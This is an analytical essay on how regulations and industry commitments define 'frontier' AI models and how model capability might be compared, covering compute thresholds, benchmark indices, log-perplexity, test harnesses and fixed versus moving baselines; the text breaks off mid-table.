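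*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) discusses whether a rule should cover models above, at or below the frontier. A rule that covers only models above the frontier concentrates on the few whose abilities are hardest to predict, but it may miss risky models that already exist. Including models at the frontier lets governments check developers' claims that those models are safe. Going below the frontier adds a margin of safety but burdens companies whose models may turn out to be harmless. The White House wording covers only models above the frontier. The Bletchley, Seoul and EU wording starts at the frontier, and a one-year lag extends below it.

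### The frontier of which date

According to Digital Watch, the companies intended the White House commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The longer that takes, the more the meaning of "current" matters. If it means July 2023, the commitments eventually cover nearly every new general-purpose model these companies make, but if it moves with the industry, they cover only models more powerful than the best at the time. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, read the clause as covering "the next generation" of models, those more powerful than the ones then released. That fits a baseline fixed in July 2023, but the firm was writing that same month, when both readings covered the same models.

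The date of the comparison matters most in the EU, because legal duties depend on it. Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with "the most advanced" models but gives no date. A model with these capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft or tampering.

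Heim and Koessler think the article "arguably" refers to whichever models are at or above the frontier at any given time. They reason that if the legislators had meant the frontier on a particular day, such as the day the Act entered into force, they would have named the day for legal certainty. A drafter can easily specify a time, as California's SB 1047 draft did with the words "in 2024".

A moving frontier is the better reading, although the argument for it relies on the article not specifying a date, which could also support a fixed one. Legislators who wanted a moving frontier could have written "at the time of assessment", and a developer might say that legal certainty favours a baseline it can look up once and rely on. But a fixed date would require choosing between the drafting, the adoption and the entry into force, and the article offers no basis for the choice. Article 51(3) also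 requires the Commission to amend the Act's thresholds when necessary so that they "reflect the state of the art", which would be odd if the frontier were supposed to stay where it was in 2024.

If Heim and Koessler are right, the Commission has to keep updating the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold above which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. In mid-2024 they put frontier models between $10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP and reported that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the bottom of their range would have reached $10^{26}$ in early 2026. Yet Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, still gives $10^{25}$ as the EU's threshold in October 2026.

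The Commission did issue guidelines in July 2025. According to Rijo, they treat a model that generates text, images or video as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds $10^{23}$ FLOP, and they require providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing $10^{25}$ FLOP. Neither rule addresses which date's models a new model has to match.

The presumption and the definition it is a proxy for can therefore give different results. A model trained with $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP falls under the presumption even if it is far less capable than the leading models, although its provider may try to show that it poses no systemic risk. The presumption does not cover a model trained with less than $10^{25}$ FLOP, as DeepSeek-R1 probably was, however capable it is. Such a model could still meet the definition, because crossing the compute threshold is sufficient for classification but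 not necessary, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes.

### One leading model or several

The Bletchley, Seoul and EU texts refer to "the most advanced models" in the plural, so it is unclear whether a new model must match the best of them, their average or only the weakest. The White House text avoids this ambiguity with "any", and the Frontier Model Forum's avoids it with "all other models", which means a new model must beat the best of them.

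The group can be large. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, listed seven frontier models in May 2026, one from each of seven companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4. If matching any one of the seven is enough, the weakest sets the limit, and adding an eighth company's model could lower it further.

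"Capabilities" is also plural, and a model can lead in mathematics while trailing in computer security. The Frontier Model Forum lets a general-purpose model qualify on either "conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments". A model with unremarkable scores on conventional benchmarks could therefore count as frontier because it did unusually well on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, for example. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses only a broad suite of general benchmarks. It acknowledges that this misses systems that are dangerous in one area and weak elsewhere, and suggests that a regulator could add separate thresholds for particular risks.

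The texts also differ on what they classify. The Seoul commitments and *Frontier AI Auditing* cover systems as well as models, while Article 3(64) concerns models. Sexton gives OpenAI Codex and Claude Cowork as examples of agentic systems (software that lets a model carry out tasks on a computer) and expects rules about models not to cover them. Under the Seoul wording, someone could create a new frontier system by building a much better harness around an existing model, without training a new one.

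### A model that scores 160

A numerical example shows how much these differences matter. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. The ECI doesn't appear in any of the six texts, so the example is only illustrative.

Suppose that in September 2026 a company finishes a general-purpose model that scores 160. The best model scores 167, and the best model a year earlier scored 150. To begin with, suppose also that companies released all their models widely as soon as they finished them. Write $m(x)$ for the new model's score and $B(t)$ for the best score at time $t$, measured in years. The main tests are then

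$$m(x) > B(t), \qquad m(x) \geq B(t), \qquad m(x) \geq B(t-1)$$

for "exceed", "match or exceed" and "no more than a year behind". The new model fails the tests against the current leader, since 160 is less than 167, and passes the test against the leader of a year ago, since 160 is more than 150.

To apply the group readings, suppose the "most advanced models" are three models scoring 167, 163 and 158. Their average is about 162.7, so the new model matches the weakest of them but falls short of both the average and the best.

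| Definition and reading | Score to beat or match | Is the 160 model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| White House, frontier of September 2026 | 167 | No |
| White House, frontier of July 2023 | GPT-4's score, below 150 | Yes |
| Bletchley, Seoul or EU, best current model | 167 | No |
| Bletchley, Seoul or EU, average of the group | 162.7 | No |
| Bletchley, Seoul or EU, weakest of the group | 158 | Yes |
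| Bletchley, Seoul or EU, frontier when the text was adopted | Below 150 | Yes |
| EU compute presumption | None | Yes, if training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP and the provider doesn't rebut the presumption |
| Frontier Model Forum | 150 | Yes |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | 150 | Yes |

The White House, Bletchley, Seoul and EU definitions can each be read as setting the limit at either the best current model or the weakest model in the leading group. Only the definitions with a one-year lag have a single reading. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would argue that the EU's Article 3(64) means the best current model, and a regulator could argue that it means the weakest in the group.

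The company can also use the lag to work out how long its model will stay in the category. If the best score rose in a straight line from 150 to 167 over the year, it passed 160 in about April 2026. The new model is then about five months behind and will drop out of both lagged definitions around April 2027, when better models will have been available for a year.

The two lagged definitions differ slightly. A new model that scored exactly 150 would count under *Frontier AI Auditing*, because it would be no more than a year behind, but not under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, because it would not outperform the old leader. The old leader would still meet the Forum's definition until a better model had been out for 12 months, because it only has to outperform "other" models that have been deployed for a year.

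A lag helps developers plan. The models that will have been on the market for a year in September 2027 are already on the market in September 2026. A company planning a training run can therefore look up the score that will define the frontier when it finishes, unless someone withdraws the leading model in the meantime. It still has to forecast its own model's score, but not its rivals' releases.

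The weakness is that the definition's reach depends on the pace of progress. In the example, the lag produces a band 17 points wide. If the best score a year earlier had been 164, the band would be three points wide and the 160 model would fall outside it, even though neither that model nor the current leader had changed. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges this and predicts that a slowdown in general capability would leave very few systems in scope. That is true if the followers stay as far behind as before, but a slowdown could also give them time to catch up, and a narrow band might then contain many models.

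The Frontier Model Forum can tolerate such effects because it uses its definition "for purposes related to its membership", so a wrong classification affects who may join an industry group rather than, as in the EU, who has legal duties. The Forum chose a category wider than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute to its work.

### Models that outsiders have never seen

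The example assumed that companies released every model they finished. Suppose instead that the model scoring 167 is unreleased and the best released model scores 158. Under the White House wording, with a moving frontier, the 160 model is covered because it exceeds every released model. The 167 model is covered for the same reason, even though it is unreleased itself. A company that keeps its best model private therefore keeps the threshold lower, so the commitments cover weaker models from its rivals than they would if it had released that model.

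Under the Bletchley and Seoul wording, the answer depends on whether the most advanced models include private ones. Article 3(64) refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models, so it is also unclear whether a developer's confidential test results count, since other companies can't consult them. Rijo describes a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the best "available at the time", which would limit the comparison to released models, but that qualification is his own and does not appear in Article 3(64).

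The Frontier Model Forum's definition handles private models best. It compares models with ones that have been in wide use for at least a year, so anyone can test the comparators, and a secret model can't affect whether other developers' models are covered. The definition still covers the secret model itself, because its 167 is above the limit of 150.

*Frontier AI Auditing* refers to "the state-of-the-art" without limiting it to released models. If some company had a private model that scored 161 in September 2025, the state of the art a year ago was 161 rather than 150, and the 160 model is more than a year behind, though its developer could not have known this. The proposed auditors could find such a model, because they would have access to non-public information and examine systems that companies deploy only internally. But to apply the definition strictly, an auditor at one company would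 need to know about private models at all the others.

Limited releases fall somewhere in between. According to Sexton, by the spring of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had models so effective at attacking and defending computer systems that they allowed only selected organisations to use them. His list of seven nevertheless includes Claude Opus 4.7 as Anthropic's entry instead of Claude Mythos, the company's restricted model. A restricted model is probably "released" in the ordinary sense of the White House clause, since some customers have it, but it is hardly "widely deployed". The Forum's twelve months might therefore not begin until the developer opens the model to the public.

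An absolute threshold avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on a comparison with other models. California's SB 53, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, and it counts the computing power that the developer "intends to use". A company can apply that test to its own plans without knowing anything about its rivals' models, published or secret.

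### Defining the frontier by possible danger

Anderljung and colleagues use "frontier" for models that "could" have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" over "do" because many of the precautions they recommend have to begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They treat an advance in the state of the art only as a sign that a model might have such capabilities.

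President Biden's executive order of October 2023 took a similar approach in its main definition. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the order covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well at tasks that posed serious risks, or "could be easily modified" to do so. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons. A model that met this definition would still have been covered after a rival released a better one.

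In 2023, the comparative and danger-based definitions covered much the same future models, since Anderljung and colleagues advised treating the next generation of leading models as possibly dangerous. The definitions already differed on some existing models. GPT-4 was at the frontier by any comparison, but Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to meet the danger-based definition.

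The definitions diverge further as people learn more about which models are dangerous. Suppose testers establish that general-purpose models become able to help a novice build a weapon at about 155 on the index. The model that scores 160 is then a frontier model in the sense of Anderljung and colleagues, and so is every later model above 155. They expected regulators eventually to identify training runs likely to produce dangerous capabilities "despite not achieving state-of-the-art performance". Under a comparative definition, the same model leaves the category once its rivals are far enough ahead, around April 2027 with a one-year lag, even though it is no less dangerous than before.

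A model can also leave the danger-based category while it is still the best in the world. If thorough tests showed that the model scoring 167 had no dangerous capabilities, there would be little reason to say that it could have them. Comparative rules would still restrict it, because it would exceed or match every other model.

The definitions also differ on specialised models. Anderljung and colleagues mention a drug-discovery system that researchers told to look for the most toxic molecules. It found more than 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons. They exclude such narrow systems from their definition because more targeted rules suit them better, but they include any foundation model that someone could adapt to the same purpose. The Bletchley Declaration covers "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm, if it matches the capabilities of the most advanced models.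 For a system that only designs molecules, that comparison makes sense only if it is limited to chemistry, and the declaration doesn't explain how to limit it.

One problem with the danger-based definition is that someone has to decide how likely and how severe a danger must be before a model "could" pose it. Anderljung and colleagues concede that their wording is too imprecise for regulation. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* also reports the criticism that "frontier AI" is hype that draws attention away from actual harms to hypothetical ones. That criticism is stronger against the danger-based definition than against a comparative one, which can identify the leading models without making any claim about harm.

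## How to measure whether one model is more powerful than another

The model that scored 160 was easy to classify because one number represented everything it could do. Real models have many scores, and a model that is ahead on one test is often behind on another. When Chen and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4, the June version did better on questions that required combining facts, while the March version did better on prime numbers. Which version was more powerful depends on how much each task counts.

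### Dominance and incomparability

Model A dominates model B if A does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. With $m_i(x)$ as the score of model $x$ on task $i$, this means

$$m_i(A) \geq m_i(B) \text{ for every } i, \quad m_i(A) > m_i(B) \text{ for at least one } i$$

If A dominates B, every average that gives each task some positive weight puts A ahead, so people can agree on the ranking without agreeing on the weights. Two models are incomparable if each beats the other on some task. To rank them, someone has to choose weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and calculate a total for each model:

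$$S(x) = \sum_i w_i \, m_i(x)$$

Suppose two models take tests in mathematics, programming and biology.

| | Model A | Model B | Who is ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90 | 70 | A |
| Programming | 80 | 75 | A |
| Biology | 40 | 80 | B |
| Total, equal weights | 70 | 75 | B |
| Total, weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 77 | 73.5 | A |

If mathematics and programming count equally, model A leads as long as biology gets less than about 24% of the total weight. A drafter worried about biological weapons would give biology more than that, and one worried about AI speeding up its own development might give it less. Both choices are reasonable, but they restrict different models.

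An average also depends on how the scores are scaled. A rise from 50 to 60 counts the same as a rise from 85 to 95, but the first removes a fifth of a model's errors and the second removes two thirds. Dominance avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

Dominance becomes rarer as testers add tasks. If two models were equally likely to win each task, and the tasks were independent, one of them would win every task 25% of the time with three tasks but only 0.2% of the time with ten. In practice, results are correlated, since a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at programming too, and a model will often dominate one that is several years older. But close rivals seldom dominate each other, and they are the models most likely to cause disputes under a comparative rule.

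A drafter can avoid having to weight tasks by requiring a model to beat the comparator on every task, or on at least one. The first rule lets a developer escape the restriction by having its model do badly on a single task. Under the second, two models can each count as more powerful than the other. This makes no sense as a ranking, but it could work as a precaution if each task represented a separate danger.

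### Measures of compute, test results and preferences

Each of the main candidate measures becomes available at a different time, which matters because some rules apply before training and others before release.

| Measure | What it records | When a developer can first have it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Before training, as a plan |
| Log-perplexity | Average error in predicting unseen text | During pretraining |
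| Single benchmark | Results on a fixed set of tasks | Usually after post-training |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | One estimate from many benchmarks | After several benchmark tests |
| Time horizon | Length of task completed at a stated success rate | After tests with a harness |
| Users' preferences | Which of two answers people choose | After many people have tried the model |

Training compute is the only measure available early enough for a rule that forbids starting a training run. However, it doesn't account for improvements in method. DeepSeek-R1, for example, outperformed GPT-4 despite using less training compute.

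A single benchmark can't distinguish between models so weak that they all score near zero, or so strong that they all score near the maximum. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship model, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 100% on the security test ExploitBench. A rule that restricted models "more powerful than GPT-6 Astra" and measured power by ExploitBench would never restrict any model, because none can score above 100%.

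Combined indices extend the range by using easy and hard benchmarks together. To calculate the ECI, Epoch AI assumes that each model $x$ has one level of capability $C_x$, and that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(x,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_x - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. A benchmark with a steeper slope separates models more sharply when their capabilities are near its difficulty. Epoch AI's software finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. Epoch AI then adjusts the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

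The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. If GPT-4 and a later model both have scores on an old benchmark, and that later model and the newest models have scores on a harder one, the method can place all of them on one scale. This is useful when the comparator is a retired model like GPT-4, although errors can accumulate with each benchmark used to link the models.

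The index still has weights, but they are harder to see because they depend on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes and on the slopes the software estimates. The formula also describes each model with a single number, so models A and B in the table above could get similar scores even though they are good at different things. Because Epoch AI estimates everything together, new data can change old scores. OpenAI's o1, for example, scored 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. Epoch AI publishes a confidence interval for each score, and a careful drafter would choose a margin at least as wide as the uncertainty in the difference between two models.

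Users' preferences give another kind of ranking. Some websites show visitors two anonymous answers to the same request and ask which is better. The sites then fit a formula much like the ECI's, which uses the difference between two models' ratings to predict how often people will prefer one to the other. How much each kind of task counts depends on how often visitors ask about it. Visitors also reward style, and most can't judge an answer to a research problem.

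A model can be capable but unpleasant to work with. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a reviewer, Theo Browne, who found that OpenAI's Astra 6.2 managed many subordinate agents well on long tasks. But when Browne asked it to make a new video game level, it stopped after two hours to ask which of two obscurely named files another part of the process would write to. A user could reasonably prefer a weaker model that asked better questions.

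Preferences may not produce a ranking. Suppose a third of users rank three models A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The site's formula would give all three models the same rating, which hides the disagreement.

The time horizon has the most intuitive unit. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the tasks to models. In one of these tasks, described by Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, the solver has to write code that processes payments across currencies and time zones without duplicating any. Experts needed an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. METR fits a curve to each model's results, which one can write as

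$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P(t)$ is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$. The 50% time horizon is $h$, and $\beta$ describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer.

Two models can be incomparable even on this single curve. Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of eight hours with $\beta = 0.5$, and model B has a 50% horizon of four hours with $\beta = 1$. At an 80% success rate, A's horizon is half an hour and B's is one hour, so a drafter who needs reliable work would rank B higher.

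Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but rejects the premise that human working time measures how hard a task is for AI, because models have failed at things people do in seconds, such as finding the letter r in "strawberry". This is a good objection to reading an eight-hour horizon as "can do any eight-hour job", but a weaker one to ranking models by their horizons, which requires only the same tasks and method for each model. A more practical limit is that METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the measure is least reliable for the leading models, which frontier-relative definitions depend on.

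### OpenAI's proposal to use log-perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies compare their models by log-perplexity. In his OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he asked the companies to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross those limits until they understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One milestone he suggested was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a starting date. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed Pachocki the same day the essay appeared.

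Log-perplexity is the loss that appeared in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4. A model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the text has $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, its log-perplexity is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Perplexity is $e^{L}$. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have $L = 0$. $e^{-L}$ is the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean). The table below includes this probability, calculated on the assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as developers usually do.

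| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | More than 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An upgraded model that worked on open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking results" in mathematics |
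| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates most of a model's intelligence, and that later techniques mainly draw it out. He adds that benchmarks go out of date, since the ones developers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated around GPT-4, while log-perplexity has remained informative throughout. He also wants a measure that works regardless of how much AI contributes to the research. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects AI-driven research could bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027.

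*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), collects reactions from several outsiders who welcomed the publication. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. A colleague of hers who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, was unsure that it was exactly right but thought it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently. A better training method lowers a model's log-perplexity even when the company uses no more compute.

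The proposal also lets us define "more powerful than GPT-4" precisely, as "having a lower log-perplexity than GPT-4". That definition was missing in 2023, and OpenAI has now published GPT-4's log-perplexity.

On log-perplexity, however, GPT-5.2 barely differs from GPT-4 by Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's chart, although OpenAI released it almost three years later. On the ECI, Epoch AI gives GPT-4 125.8 points and GPT-5.2 153.8. That gap of 28 points is larger than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A rule restricting models more powerful than GPT-4 would clearly cover GPT-5.2 if it used the ECI, but if it used log-perplexity, requiring even a small margin over GPT-4 could exempt GPT-5.2.

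Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, except for GPT-4.5, which was simply larger. In a list of weaknesses reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises capability without lowering perplexity. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 score about the same, although many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing and GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's entry on Sexton's May 2026 list of frontier models.

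The flat stretch in the chart could also be partly a measurement error, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible. One possible cause he mentions is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which tends to produce fewer, longer tokens. Each token is then harder to predict, so the average error per token rises even if the model predicts the whole text equally well. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's test text, a later model that scored 0.91 would have scored about 0.86 with the old one. The tokenizer change would then hide an improvement more than half as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

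Either explanation is a reason not to apply the letter's phrase using the published figures alone. If the flat stretch is real, log-perplexity did not reflect most of the progress of nearly three years. If the tokenizer caused it, the figures for GPT-4 and its successors are not on the same scale.

### Comparing log-perplexity between companies

The tokenizer problem is worse when comparing models from different companies, because many companies use different tokenizers. Suppose two models predict the same text of 1,000 bytes (a byte is roughly one English character). Model A splits the text into 250 tokens and has an average error of 0.80 per token, for a total error of 200. Model B splits it into 200 tokens and has an average error of 0.95, for a total of 190. B predicts the whole text better, but its log-perplexity, which is the average error per token, is worse.

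Dividing the total by the number of bytes removes this effect. To express the result in bits, one also divides by $\ln 2$:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{N \cdot L}{(\text{number of bytes}) \cdot \ln 2}$$

A then scores 0.29 bits per byte and B scores 0.27, which correctly puts B ahead. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this measure when Microsoft published its own figure. In his statement, quoted by Mowshowitz, he reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies' numbers are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test text, access that Suleyman called "a special case".

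Comparing different companies' models would require a shared text, which is difficult to choose. OpenAI's figures come from a fixed sample of its own internal code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Rivals can't see the text unless OpenAI shares it, and if OpenAI published it, developers might train on it, deliberately or by accident. An outside body could keep a secret test set and run every company's base model on it, but it would need access to models that companies guard closely.

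The sample is also small, which OpenAI admits. Chance matters less when two models are tested on the same text, because an unusually hard passage raises both errors. Chance probably would not explain the whole fall from 0.99 to below 0.8, but it could easily change the order of two models that are nearly equal.

The choice of text also weights the result. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers commonly report perplexity on one undivided body of text, although such text mixes several kinds of language. If one model predicts code better than its rival but medical papers worse, which model has the better average depends on how much of each the test contains. OpenAI's sample is all code, so medical papers have no weight. Pachocki says code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

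Setting a margin is harder still. Text is never fully predictable, so log-perplexity has an unknown floor above zero. Suppose the floor is 0.60. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 removes 20% of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.66 removes 40%. Pachocki expects smaller gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, a margin of 0.04 would allow a modest improvement today and a very large one later.

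Google DeepMind researchers object that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. People write plausible falsehoods, and a model that predicts their text well will predict those too. This objection matters to someone choosing a reliable assistant, but it matters less for a rule about power, since a model can be untruthful and still very capable.

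Mowshowitz raises a more serious doubt about whether falling log-perplexity explains why OpenAI's models got better at mathematics, since nearly everything about them was improving at the same time. Pachocki himself stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Log-perplexity can therefore suggest that a new base model is stronger than the last one, but it doesn't show whether the model has become dangerous.

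Log-perplexity is most useful within one company, with the same tokenizer and the same text, as an early sign that the next model will be stronger. Mowshowitz would accept that as a start, and he wants Anthropic and Google to publish their figures even if nobody can yet compare them. He thinks securities law may prevent Anthropic from doing so before mid-December, because the company recently sold shares to the public. The ECI is better for a rule that has to rank different companies' finished models. Regulators could also use both measures and restrict a model if it beats the comparator on either log-perplexity or tested capability. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" would allow this.

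### Disagreement about the leader

Frontier-relative definitions need to identify the leading model, and in September 2026 two well-known indices gave different answers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month and called it the most intelligent model in the world. Astra ranked first on the ECI, with a score of 167. But in *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (2026), Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported that Astra was tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 points. A rule for models that match the single best one would have covered both models under the Artificial Analysis index, but only Astra under the ECI.

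Newer versions did not settle which model was more powerful. In November Willison wrote that Astra 6.2 was not scoring quite as high as Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks. A model can lead on various benchmarks without leading on all of them, and OpenAI could point to any on which its model was ahead.

Scores from the same index can also mislead when they come from different dates. Artificial Analysis's page *OpenAI* lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. After the release of Astra 6.2, its page *GPT-6 Astra* gave the original Astra 57 points, four more than in early September. A reader comparing the two pages would conclude that Astra was weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. Artificial Analysis probably revised the index in between, as it does from time to time. If a law set its limit at 55 points without naming an edition of the index, Astra would have been below the limit in September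 and above it in November without any change to the model.

### Test conditions

A model can get two very different scores on the same benchmark on the same day, depending on the harness used to test it. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory.

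OpenAI put the 99.9% score in its announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, declared the benchmark "now saturated", according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. With the standard harness, Astra scored only 62.7%. Suppose a rival's new model scored 80% with its developer's own harness. It would count as more powerful than Astra if compared with the 62.7% score, but less powerful if compared with the 99.9% score. A fair comparison would use the standard harness for both models or let each company use its own.

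The amount of computation a model may use while answering has a similar effect. *o3 is important, but not because of benchmarks* recounts that when OpenAI presented its o3 model in December 2024, the model scored 87% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles with the most computation and 76% with less. The benchmark's creators had offered a prize for an open-source solution that reached 85%. o3 was not open-source, but its scores show that the same model can be above or below a limit depending on how much computation it uses.

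The differences are smaller on broad indices, though they can still matter. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-5.6 Sol 59, 58 and 56 points at three settings that control how much it reasons. Sol leads GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, by four points when both are at their highest settings, but by only one point when Sol is at the lowest of the three and Terra stays at its highest.

Testers can separate these effects by changing one thing at a time. OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, does this using 2,158 text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert knowledge. It keeps the model the same and varies the search engine, the format of the request and the maximum number of searches. In August 2026 the best result was 77.4%, from Claude Opus 5 with up to 25 rounds of searching. That score reflects both the model and its search setup, so a regulator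 who attributed it to Claude Opus 5 alone would overstate the model's ability.

### Comparing models or whole systems

A score depends on the model $x$, the harness $h$ and the computation $c$ that the model may use during the test, so the measure is really $m(x, h, c)$. A drafter who wants to compare models can fix the other two:

$$m(x, h_0, c_0) > m(b, h_0, c_0)$$

If every model is tested in the same harness, any difference in results comes from the models. However, a standard harness may suit one model better than another, or leave out tools that everyone uses in practice. ARC Prize's standard harness showed what Astra could do under the same conditions as its rivals, but it missed much of what Astra could do with OpenAI's software.

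The alternative is to give each model the best harness available and the same limit on computation:

$$\max_h m(x, h, c_0) > \max_h m(b, h, c_0)$$

Testing each model with its best harness comes closer to measuring what a determined user could achieve, which matters more for safety. But testers cannot know whether they have found the best harness. If someone builds a better one for the comparator next year, the comparator becomes more powerful without any further training by its developer, and the limit rises.

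Companies often improve the model and the harness together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to a gain. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that computer tasks on a benchmark called Mind2Web took 1.9 times less time than with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also updated the harness, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from Astra. A rule about systems would count the whole gain, but a rule about models would require testing the old model in the new harness.

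Whether to compare models or complete systems should depend on what the rule restricts. A rule about training should compare models, because training produces a model and the developer may not have written the surrounding software (the harness) yet. To be cautious, testers could give the model the best tools they have, since users will add such tools later. A rule about release should compare complete systems as customers would use them, including at the highest level of computation offered. It should also require a new comparison when the company makes a major change to the software, even if the model stays the same.

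The retired GPT-4 is a poor comparator on either approach, because most of its published scores predate the harnesses and reasoning methods of 2026. If a regulator compared those scores with a current system's, the difference would reflect three years of progress in the surrounding software as well as in the models.

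## How fixed and moving baselines change what is restricted

Even if regulators knew exactly how capable GPT-4 was in March 2023, a ceiling at that level would restrict different developers each year, because improvements in training methods reduce the compute needed to reach it.

### A GPT-4 ceiling after three and a half years

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, then after $t$ years a developer can match GPT-4 with

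$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{g^{t}}$$

where $C_0$ is GPT-4's own training compute, about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. September 2026 is three and a half years after GPT-4's release. With a threefold yearly gain, the divisor is about 47 and the developer needs about $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. With a sixfold gain, the divisor is about 530 and $4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP is enough.

Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip from 2020, performs $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations in a week at full speed. The last column below uses this figure to relate the quantities to chips, assuming 1,000 A100s running at 40% of full speed.

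| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed to match GPT-4 in September 2026 | Time on 1,000 A100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | About five years |
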